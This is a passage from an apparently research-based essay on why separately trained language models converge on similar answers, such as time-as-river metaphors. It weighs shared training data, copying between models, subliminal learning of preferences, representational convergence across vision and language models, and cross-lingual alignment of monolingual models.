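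*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that current models tend to reuse a few names, places and jobs in their stories, including a lighthouse keeper called Elias. The name is uncommon in literature and on the web. In OLMo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contain any of 11 unusual words typical of the pattern. These stories make up less than one in a million of the documents the model trained on, yet they have an outsized influence on its fiction.

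The general statistics of language can't easily explain why models use a name that is rare in ordinary text. Frequency in the post-training data doesn't explain it either, since about 96% of the stories that OLMo saw at that stage contain none of these words. The study suggests that the model may favour the few stories that do contain them because post-training leads models to prefer the least risky subject matter, but it leaves this for others to test.

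### A favourite that changed

Fortier and colleagues describe fine-tuning as revealing preferences that the base model already has. This fits Llama's preference for the river and the number 7, but their own results show its preferences changing on other topics. Under the assistant-style prompt, the Llama base model preferred a bridge for language, a time machine for nostalgia and a light for hope. After fine-tuning on examples that mentioned none of these topics, it kept only the river and the shadow, and preferred a map for language, a photograph for nostalgia and a compass for hope.

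The bridge was one of the two favourites that all three base models shared, so even agreement between base models may not last through fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several strong associations for a topic, and that prompts and training data determine which one appears. If so, two models could agree because pretraining gave them some of the same associations, because post-training made the same one more likely to appear, or both.

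OLMo's metaphors for time suggest that the choice matters. The base model favoured comparing time to a thief. Fortier and colleagues print one representative answer to "Write a metaphor involving time" from each of their four post-trained models after each of the three stages. All 12 use a river, including the three from OLMo 3 7B. If the post-trained OLMo still used a thief 85% of the time, the chance that three independent answers would all avoid it is about 0.3% (0.15³).

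Three chosen answers are a small sample, and the two prompts were worded differently, so the change may not be due to training. If training did cause it, OLMo and Llama disagreed about time as base models and came to agree during fine-tuning, which the general statistics of English would not fully explain. OLMo's fine-tuning data includes answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so OLMo may have learned the river metaphor from those answers.

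## Could shared documents or copying explain the agreement?

OLMo may have learned the river from OpenAI's models, and other models have also learned from competitors' output. The strongest case against the language explanation combines such copying with shared documents. If companies collect the same web pages and add text that other companies' models wrote, their models could agree even if the statistics of language had no effect.

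In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 legal quantities, such as how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take. The models' answers varied less than the people's. They name overlapping web data as one likely cause and also point to similar architectures, similar fine-tuning and training objectives that reward models for capturing statistical regularities, but they did not test any of these causes.

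### How much text do models share?

Much of the shared material comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes an archive of web pages. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) reviews developers' descriptions of their training data. According to these descriptions, the GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi families were all trained on parts of the archive, and the first three were also trained on Wikipedia and collections of books. The descriptions mostly cover older models, because reports published after 2023 rarely list sources. Meta named specific sources for its first Llama model, but for Llama 4 it mentioned only public data, licensed data and information from its own products.

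Two developers who start from the same archive can keep different pages because each chooses its own crawls and filters. *FinGPT* (2023) compares two Finnish collections made from Common Crawl. The larger collection contained 65% of the web addresses in the smaller one, and the smaller contained 29% of those in the larger. About a quarter of all the addresses in the combined list appear in both collections.

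For English, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that half of the unique documents in RedPajama, an open training collection, came from C4, an older collection built from Common Crawl. Exact matching can badly understate such overlap. Another collection, mC4-en, drew on all the crawl data behind C4 and more, and has about ten times as many documents. If it had kept every page in C4, those pages would make up about 10% of it, but exact matches make up only 0.04%. The researchers suspect the figure is so low because the two collections format the same pages differently.

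Overlap also varies widely between pairs of collections. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found that C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens of Arabic, while CulturaX and ArabicWeb24 share only 0.41 billion. *RefinedGAW* (2026) is a collection of German academic web pages and PDFs. A search of three other German collections found no matches for 88% of its documents. So a large collection in one language can have little overlap with others, at least in a specialised area.

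Even text collections from the same archive have recognisable differences. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) examined seven popular collections based on Common Crawl and found that passages can be traced to their collection fairly reliably. This weakens the idea that all developers train on practically the same text.

None of these figures measures how much text two current commercial models share. The overlap is probably large, but its size matters less for common comparisons than for rare ones, because any large sample of English will include many comparisons to rivers. Shared documents are a better explanation for long identical phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote, but copying could explain those phrases just as well.

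### Text that other models wrote

Model-written text enters pretraining both by accident and on purpose. Vu and colleagues cite research estimating that up to 40% of content on popular sites such as Quora is AI-generated. They also point to Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on synthetic textbooks from the beginning. In post-training, developers use model-written text openly, as OLMo's fine-tuning data shows.

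A small amount of shared or copied text might be enough to explain the agreement. Fortier and colleagues could make Llama compare time to a sandwich using five to seven copies of one example, and reinforcing a comparison that a model already favours should be easier than teaching it an implausible new one.

Vu and colleagues tested what happens when models are repeatedly trained on each other's text. They trained three copies of OPT-350m, a small open model from Facebook: one on questions about physics, chemistry and biology, one on school mathematics, and one on school science. In each of 15 generations, every model wrote new text, and the researchers pooled it and trained each model on a mixture of the pool and older data.

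When the mixture included no pooled text, each model did poorly on the others' subjects. In one comparison, a model had a loss of about 3 on a task where the specialist's loss was about 2. When half the data came from the pool, the first model's loss fell to about 2, so copying had made the models similarly able. But all three began as the same model, and the researchers measured their loss on test questions, not whether they gave the same answers to open-ended requests.

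A simplified version of this set-up, with invented numbers, shows what copying does to a preference. Suppose model A uses a river in 80% of its metaphors for time and model B in 20%. Each new generation learns half from its model's original data and half from the pooled output of both, and reproduces the mixture faithfully. The pool contains 50% rivers, so

A: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%
B: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%

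The gap has halved, but the river's average popularity is still 50%, as it was at the start, so further generations change nothing.

Equal exchange therefore can't produce a large river majority from models that didn't already favour the river on average. Copying could produce one if most developers trained their models on the output of the same few models. If every developer's fine-tuning data included GPT-4 answers that used a river, GPT-4's preference could spread to all their models. This is plausible, given how often developers use the output of leading models, but it doesn't explain why the leading model chose the river.

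### Can a preference pass through unrelated text?

A search for river metaphors might miss some copying. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a preference from a teacher model's text that doesn't mention it. The researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student often started naming the owl as its favourite animal.

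The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. One student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. They trained this student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the figure was 3%.

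If this worked between any two models, almost any chatbot text on the web could spread preferences. But the theoretical explanation depends on a shared starting point. Let the student's weights be w and the teacher's be w + d, where d is the small change that made the teacher love owls. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, we take its dot product with d:

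d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher's weights or not at all, even if the text contains only numbers. If the student started from different weights than the teacher, the difference in outputs would no longer be Jd, and the argument would fail.

Experiments mostly fit this account, although a shared start is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used lists of numbers to pass animal preferences between small open models, from teacher to student. They compared each student with controls taught by unbiased teachers. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded every control's, and how much it typically rose in those runs.

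| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

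The lower rows show real transfer, since far more students beat the controls than we would expect by chance. The transfer is usually tiny, though one student with different starting weights and text order gained 61 points. Some of the largest gains in Pythia came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

Other experiments found even less transfer between unrelated models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved at counting by 16.8 percentage points after training only on those answers. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the hidden signal transfers between the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3, but not in the same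 way between families.

An important exception is another experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which the student wrote the text itself and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. Preferences then passed between different models about as easily as when teacher and student were the same model, and in 26 of 30 pairs of different models the student acquired the teacher's preference for bears. But the probabilities included those of animal words. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia to the 410-million-weight one once the researchers excluded animal names. The preference was visible in the probabilities the student learned from, though not to someone reading the text. This training also requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a company has for its own models but usually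 not in full for a competitor's.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no transfer with Llama 3.1. They did get a Qwen student to prefer wolves, but the preference depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. The student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with its training instructions and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. They attributed the whole effect to LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this, and Tang and colleagues obtained transfer when they adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA.

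Subliminal learning may well make a company's models resemble each other, including the two Qwen models that wrote the same motto. It's a poor explanation for why Google's and OpenAI's models both use the river metaphor, since their starting weights are presumably unrelated. If copying causes that agreement, it is more likely because one model's river metaphors appear in another's training data.

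### Models that share every document

If shared documents were enough to make models behave alike, models trained on the same documents should agree very closely. The runs that Fehlauer and colleagues compared come close to testing this. Tang and colleagues explain that the seed in these models changes both the starting weights and the order of the text, but every run used the same collection, the Pile.

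The runs converged, diverged and then slowly converged again, except in the smallest models. The second convergence began around when models learn to reuse patterns from earlier in a passage, which may help stabilise their predictions. The same phases appeared when Fehlauer and colleagues tested whether the models gave higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones.

Separate runs agreed best on words that were very easy to predict. The researchers sorted words by surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a fully trained model gives a word, so a word with a 50% probability has a surprisal of 1 bit. The runs agreed less on words at or above 1 bit, and how far above made little difference. A metaphor's vehicle often falls in this range, as "river" does when its probability is 40% and its surprisal is therefore 1.3 bits.

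Shared text doesn't guarantee shared preferences in small models, though it might be enough at commercial scale. Identical documents also have identical language statistics, so even perfect agreement between training runs on the same documents wouldn't show whether the specific documents or the statistics of the language were responsible.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, varied more conditions. They trained models with three architectures (a transformer, Mamba and RWKV) on the same web text in the same order, using six seeds for each architecture. They recorded the probability each model gave to words in ordinary sentences that were not in its training data. From training step 80 onward, the logarithms of these probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher between seeds and between architectures.

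Architecture evidently has little effect on which words a model assigns high probability, which counts against one part of the shared recipe explanation. This is weaker evidence about whether models give the same answers. If we cube all of a model's probabilities and rescale them, the new log probabilities correlate perfectly with the old ones, but in the earlier sharpening example, this change raised the river's share of answers from 40% to 70%.

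Michaelov and colleagues also compared models of 14 million to 12 billion weights trained on different collections, the Pile and OpenWebText. All went through the same phases. Their predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then of two-word sequences, then of longer ones.

Word frequency, the frequency of five-word sequences and similarity to the surrounding words together explained at least half of the variation in the models' predictions after the earliest training steps. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the counts from a model's own training text with counts from the other collection. This is the most useful result for the language explanation because it shows that two large collections of English can have much the same statistics, at least over short sequences, as that explanation requires. However, the collections aren't fully separate, because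 the Pile includes a successor to OpenWebText.

Copying from chatbots can't explain these similarities, because OpenWebText dates from 2019 and the Pile from 2020, before ChatGPT was released. But the models agree about the next word in ordinary sentences, and neither team had its models produce metaphors. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main cause of the shared phases, which would make them an effect of the training method rather than of language.

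### When models make the same mistakes

Two models from different developers should both get an easy question right, so their agreement on it needs no special explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Set of models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
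|---|---|---|
| 349 open models | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models, many of them commercial | 60% | 33% |

The researchers then estimated how much a shared developer or architecture increases agreement. In the larger set, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points, and a shared architecture added 7.6. So even when two models share both, these factors account for only about a third of their agreement above chance (14.2 of roughly 41 points).

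More accurate models also agreed more often. In the set with commercial models, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones, while a shared developer added only 2.2 points. We would expect this if better models come closer to the same distribution, whether through shared documents or through language. It could also happen if the more accurate models are newer and were trained on more of each other's output.

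Random guessing is probably too low a baseline, because test writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. Suppose 70% of mistakes on a question go to one wrong answer and 15% to each of two others. Two test-takers with nothing in common who both get it wrong will then choose the same answer 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), close to the 60% in the table. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others.

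They also had 20 models rate how well résumés suited various jobs, and measured the models' errors by subtracting human ratings from theirs. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, and being from the same company made no significant difference. Here too, the baseline is above zero. If two models and a person gave unrelated ratings with the same spread, subtracting the person's ratings from both models' ratings would produce a correlation of 0.5.

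Some pairs of models agree too closely for any general explanation. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Both were wrong on about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. When models from different companies match this closely, one probably derives from the other, or both derive from the same model. Including a few such pairs in a sample of supposedly independent models would exaggerate how much language itself makes models agree.

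### How much could these rivals account for?

Shared documents and copying could together account for all the agreement among the commercial models in the river experiments. Any two of those models may have trained on many of the same pages, and any of them may have been trained on another's answers. Until somebody rules out these causes, the agreement can't be used as evidence that language itself makes models behave alike.

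Copying fits some of the evidence badly, however. A model that learns content from another model's answers should also learn how those answers begin and end. Yet when Qiu and colleagues compared models, the answers were most alike in overall meaning and least alike in their openings and closings. Developers could have added their own greetings in later training, so the mismatch doesn't rule out copying, but it suggests that copying isn't the main reason for the agreement.

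Shared documents fit that pattern better, because two models could take the same ideas from the web and learn their ways of responding separately. But neither shared documents nor the language explanation yet explains why models choose the river, since frequency in pretraining text doesn't by itself predict which answers models converge on.

A model trained only on text from before 1930 would have seen no chatbot output and would share little training data with a modern model except old books. If it also compared time to a river, copying could not explain the agreement, and shared documents would be a much weaker explanation than they are for today's assistants.

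## Do separately trained models build the same internal map of meaning?

A model trained only on photographs shares no training documents with a language model and can't have copied a chatbot's answers. It can't write metaphors, but researchers can compare how the two models arrange the same things internally. If separately trained models all arrange things alike, that might explain why language models give the same answers.

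### Comparing maps that have different coordinates

We can treat a model's internal representations of words or images as arrows, as we do with embeddings, but we can't compare two models' arrows directly. Ramidi and Scharp point out that if we train the same embedding method twice on the same text, the arrow for "cat" points in a different direction each time, because every arrow starts out random. Only its relations to the other arrows stay the same.

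In an invented example, three models represent four words as arrows in two dimensions. Model A puts "time" at 0°, "river" at 30°, "thief" at −40° and "brick" at 150°. Model B has the same arrows, all rotated by 90°. The cosine similarity between A's "time" and B's "time" is 0, which would suggest the two are unrelated, but any two words are as similar to each other in B as they are in A. Model C keeps "time" and "river" at the same angles as A but moves "thief" to −80° and "brick" to 100°.

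| Pair of words | Similarity in models A and B | Similarity in model C |
|---|---|---|
| time, river | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| time, thief | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| river, thief | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| river, brick | −0.50 | 0.34 |
| time, brick | −0.87 | −0.17 |
| thief, brick | −0.98 | −1.00 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the columns of such a table. The rank correlation is 1 between A and B and 0.71 between A and C.

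Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how often items have the same nearest neighbours in two models, whatever the exact numbers are. In all three models, the nearest word to "time" is "river", the nearest to both "river" and "thief" is "time", and the nearest to "brick" is "river". The overlap is therefore 100% for every pair of models, even though C's map is quite different. Real studies use a thousand items or more and usually compare the ten nearest neighbours of each.

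A third measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' full sets of distances. It equals 1 only if one model's distances are a rescaled copy of the other's.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The current debate began when Huh and colleagues claimed that all capable models converge on the same representation of reality. They gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions, then counted how many of each image's nearest neighbours in a vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap was higher for language models that were better at language.

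The overlap itself was modest. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the language model OpenLLaMA and DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. On average, 13.5% of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models, compared with about 1% by chance.

Huh and colleagues proposed three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. The second and third are properties of networks, so any agreement they produce would count as an effect of a shared recipe.

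If models do converge on the world itself, language has no special role. Ramidi and Scharp accept a common structure but deny that it must be a fundamental level of reality, since humans on Earth produced all the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the more basic doubt that some of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation.

### Translating without a dictionary

If two maps have the same shape, we should be able to line them up without knowing which points correspond. In the four-word example, the gaps between A's neighbouring arrows are 30°, 120°, 170° and 40°. Anyone given B's arrows without labels could rotate them until the gaps matched A's, then read the words from A's labels.

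*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) does this for real embedding models with a method called vec2vec. The method learns an adapter for each model and a shared translator, which together map both models' embeddings into a common space. Its training uses no matched pairs of embeddings of the same text from the two models.

In one test, vec2vec translated embeddings into the space of a model called GTR. The researchers compared each translation with 8,192 candidates, including GTR's own embedding of the same text. That embedding ranked first 99% of the time, and its average rank was 1.19. With an older technique, optimal transport, it almost never ranked first, and its average rank was 2,774. Yet optimal transport's translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 to the correct embedding, not far below vec2vec's 0.80, so a high cosine similarity can mean very little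 here, as with the metaphors.

This is strong evidence that some text-embedding models have nearly the same map. But the researchers trained and tested vec2vec on the same kind of text, so the 99% may not apply to other kinds. The result also doesn't show why the maps match, because the models may share documents and training methods as well as a language.

Matching across images and text is much less accurate. Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues matched vision and language models without paired examples, then used the match to sort small photographs into ten classes with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. Koepke and colleagues argue that results like this come from restricted settings and don't scale to realistic collections of images and text.

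### How much of the similarity is real?

Similarity scores can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. The first is width, the number of values in each representation. For a fixed number of items, two sets of random representations score higher on CKA the wider they are. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

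To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that captions no longer belong to their images, and then find the best score again. They do this many times and take a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. An observed score s becomes

calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if s is below c. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the large model no longer looks more aligned.

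Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them, much like models A and C in the example. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

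Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbours match in any detail. In a collection of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any vaguely similar object, because the collection contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between OpenLLaMA and DINOv2 fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. It held steady only if they also enlarged the neighbourhood, to 1% of the collection, so the two kinds of model match on broad categories but on little of the detail.

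Models of the same kind agree much more closely. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still overlapped by 35% to 62% in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models written descriptions of images and compared how the models ranked similarities within a single category, such as one breed of dog. The models' rankings had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

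This contrast matters more for the language explanation than the Platonic hypothesis does. The structure of the world could explain the broad categories, since DINOv2 learned them without training on text. But it is a weaker explanation for the finer detail that language models share with each other and not with vision models. That detail more likely comes from something the language models have in common, which could be the statistics of language, shared documents, a shared training recipe or copying. Because time can't be photographed, its resemblance to a river is presumably part of this finer detail too.

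Changing a model's random starting point doesn't seem to change the detail of its internal map much. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds. As the comparison grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned images, the overlap between these models barely changed, while the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 9.1% to 0.85%. But the Pythia models also shared the same training text and recipe, either of which could be keeping them alike.

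Researchers still disagree about whether only neighbourhoods converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect every item in a map. More capable models agreed more about which links belong in the tree, even after calibration, but this trend flattened as the test required link lengths to match more closely. The paper therefore argues that models converge on relations at both the local and the global scale, and much less on distances. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree comparison mostly repeats the neighbour result.

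Shi and colleagues also found that the correction can itself distort the results. The threshold for CKA depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, although the family had only three sizes. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

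Small technical choices can matter just as much. Huh and colleagues' method limits extreme values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out that step for the BLOOMZ language models, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap at the middle layers went from 0.84 to −0.92. I would not rely much on claims that models converge with size until the trend holds across such choices. The evidence that existing language models match closely is stronger.

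### Is language the attractor?

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) make a bolder proposal in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*. They claim that as models become more powerful, their representations converge toward the semantic structure of language, whatever data the models learned from. Under the Platonic hypothesis, representations converge toward the structure of the world instead.

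Zhang and colleagues compared 29 language models, 22 vision models and seven models of point clouds, which describe objects as sets of points in three-dimensional space. They used cycle-kNN, which can give a different score in each direction, whereas neighbour overlap and CKA give the same score whichever model comes first. To go from vision to language, we start with an item and find its ten nearest neighbours in the language model. We then find the ten nearest neighbours of each of those in the vision model. The cycle succeeds if this second set includes the original item.

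| Direction | Successful cycles | Successful cycles in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Vision to language | 57.7% | 56.6% |
| Point clouds to language | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| Point clouds to vision | 72.0% | 67.4% |

The difference between vision and language is only about one percentage point, but on average it favours language for each of the 22 vision models. The largest difference, though, is between point clouds and vision, which doesn't involve language. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as movement toward the more abstract kind of data.

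However, the measure doesn't detect movement. It tends to give a higher score when the first step goes through the model whose related items are more tightly clustered, and Zhang and colleagues' simulations show that a difference in density is enough to produce a gap. Their proof that the measure is asymmetric uses two fixed lists of six numbers, neither of which is moving toward anything. With two neighbours per item, five of the six cycles succeed in one direction and three in the other.

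To show that language is an attractor, researchers would have to track models during training and see them approach it from different starting points. Zhang and colleagues measured each model once, after training, and left changes during training to future work. The gap also didn't depend on model size, which might serve as a rough substitute for training time.

They also point out that language models agree with each other most, with an average CKA of 0.904, compared with 0.857 for vision models and 0.440 for point-cloud models. This could be because language models are already close to the attractor, or because their training data and designs are more similar than those of the other models. Greater model width also inflates CKA. The evidence supports the narrower claim that language models group related items somewhat more coherently than vision models do.

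### From similar maps to similar answers

Two models whose maps match perfectly can still give different answers. Suppose models A and B each choose between "river" and "thief" as a metaphor for time, and the probability of each word is proportional to e raised to 5 times its similarity to "time". If the similarity is 0.1 higher for "river" than for "thief", both models choose "river" 62% of the time. If post-training then adds 1 to the exponent for "thief" in model B, B chooses "thief" 62% of the time, although its map hasn't changed.

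In a real language model, the output layer does this last step, using a separate set of weights to turn the final representation into a score for every possible next word. Studies of representational similarity usually compare the representations and leave out the output layer, so they can miss the difference that determines whether a model writes about a river or a thief.

Having the same nearest neighbours guarantees even less about how alike two models behave. Model C has the same nearest neighbours as A, but its "thief" is further from "time", so the same formula gives the river 97% instead of 62%. If Gröger and colleagues are right that models agree on neighbours but not on distances, two models could have the same most common choice and still use it at very different rates.

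Models can also give the same answers with different internal maps. Shi and colleagues explain that if we stretch or rotate a model's representations and make the opposite change in its output layer, its outputs stay the same. They tested the consequences with linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. In theory, with unlimited data, every run should learn the same reconstruction. But with ordinary training, none of the 500 pairs of runs had internal maps that met the researchers' standard for a match.

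The maps did match reliably when the researchers added weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small. In this simple case, that setting determined whether the maps matched but didn't change what the networks could do. Language models are far more complicated, but Koepke and colleagues cite work by Smith and by Kumar in which networks also behaved alike despite misaligned representations.

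A shared map could still limit the images that models choose from. If "brick" is far from "time" in every model, no model is likely to choose it as an image for time without a special reason. This would fit the base models that Fortier and colleagues prompted, which had different favourites but mostly drew them from the same familiar images. The output layer, the prompt and post-training would then determine which of those images a model picks.

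Nobody seems to have tested this by measuring both the internal maps and the open-ended answers of the same models. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 would be a good pair to start with, because one base model preferred the river as a metaphor for time and the other preferred the thief. If their maps matched closely around "time", the map alone could not explain either choice.

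## Does the agreement hold across human languages?

Most of the language models compared so far learned from English, so they share both a language and many training documents. Comparing models trained on different languages helps separate the effects of the two. A model trained only on Chinese and one trained only on Portuguese share almost no sentences in their training data, so they can't have memorised the same phrases. If their internal representations still match, the likely cause is something common to human languages or to the world their speakers describe.

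Two other causes remain possible. Many texts exist in translation, so the two models may have been trained on the same novel in different languages. Writers in different countries also cover the same topics, such as wars, elections and football.

### Models that have read only one language

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* using Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language. They used the English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese models, which gives 36 pairs. The nine models have the same design, and each has 125 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text, but their vocabularies and training texts differ.

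The researchers gave each model the same sentences in its own language, then compared the models' maps using centred kernel alignment (CKA), where a perfect match scores 1. As a control, they shuffled one language's sentences so that none was paired with its translation. The shuffled scores come from the same models and sentences, so they include the inflation from model width that Gröger and colleagues identified.

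| Models compared | Translations | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Goldfish models, whole sentences | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Nine Goldfish models, single words | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Five larger models from different research groups | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The exact levels are a little uncertain. When the words in a sentence are averaged another way, the paper's summary gives 0.72 and 0.15, but the pairs listed in its appendix average 0.79 and 0.23. The gap is almost the same in both.

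Single words match much less well than sentences. This is relevant to metaphors, where models differ over a single noun.

The five larger models have about a billion weights each and were trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian respectively. Their makers worked separately, but all five models are transformers, and the English and Chinese ones have the same architecture. Zhou and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the models' independence when they describe them as sharing only the objective of modelling text.

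The match grew each time the training text was increased, from 5 up to 1,000 megabytes, although the models trained on more text were also larger. It was also closer between related languages, at 0.82 for English and German compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Of the measures the researchers tried, difference in grammar predicted the match best, with a rank correlation of −0.64. But languages with similar grammar also tend to be related and to have speakers who live near each other. People in neighbouring countries write about many of the same things, so grammar may not be the cause.

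When the researchers compared models trained on 1,000 megabytes of text with models trained on 100, each model's closest match was the one in its own language. Part of the map therefore seems specific to a language, unless the models matched only because their training data shared some documents.

### Rotating one map onto another

CKA measures how alike two maps are but doesn't line them up. For that, Zhou and colleagues used a method called Procrustes. Let each row of a table X be the English model's representation of a sentence, and the same row of Y be the French model's representation of its translation. The method finds the W that minimises

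‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

Under this condition, W can rotate or reflect the English map but not stretch it, so the angle between any two sentences stays the same. The method can succeed only if those angles are already similar in French.

They fitted a rotation for each pair of languages on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. After the rotation, the nearest sentence in the other language was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible methods, which could stretch or bend the map, found the translation only about 81% of the time. These results are better evidence than the CKA scores that the models place the same sentences close together.

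The researchers then tested whether a model could use what another had learned. They gave the German model a sentence such as "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" (the capital of France is) and replaced its representation of France with the English model's rotated representation of another country. This raised the probability the German model gave to the other country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself and about 50% when it was random. With French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models included, the success rate ranged from 66% to 85%.

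The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but its measure counts any rise in the other capital's probability, even if the original capital remains the most likely prediction. A capital is also a fact with the same correct answer in every language, unlike a metaphor for time, which has no correct answer.

### Could translated text explain the match?

Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each of the nine training collections for foreign text. At most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English collections were English. Hidden English is therefore an unlikely cause of the agreement, but the check can't detect translations, because a German translation of an English novel is German text.

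Some indirect evidence suggests that translations matter little. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) varied how much translated text models received in pretraining. After about 200 billion tokens, the amount of translated text made no difference to how well the languages aligned. However, those models learned several languages together and saw far more text than the Goldfish models.

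Artificial languages avoid the problem of human documents. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, generated sentences in four levels. A rule replaces each symbol with two symbols from the level below, so one symbol at the top becomes 16 words at the bottom. Two languages share the rules at the upper levels but have different rules and symbols at the lower ones, somewhat as English and French speakers might word the same thought differently.

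The researchers trained a separate network on each language, each from different starting weights. Although the languages had no words in common, the networks' middle layers arranged translated sentences in similar ways. The similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels. For a single network trained on both languages, it also grew with the amount of training data.

The theory explains why the networks match best in their middle layers. To predict the next word, an ideal learner first works out the abstract content of the words it has seen. It then predicts how that content will continue and turns the prediction back into words. The two languages share only the abstract content, so the networks become less alike again near the output, where they turn that content into words.

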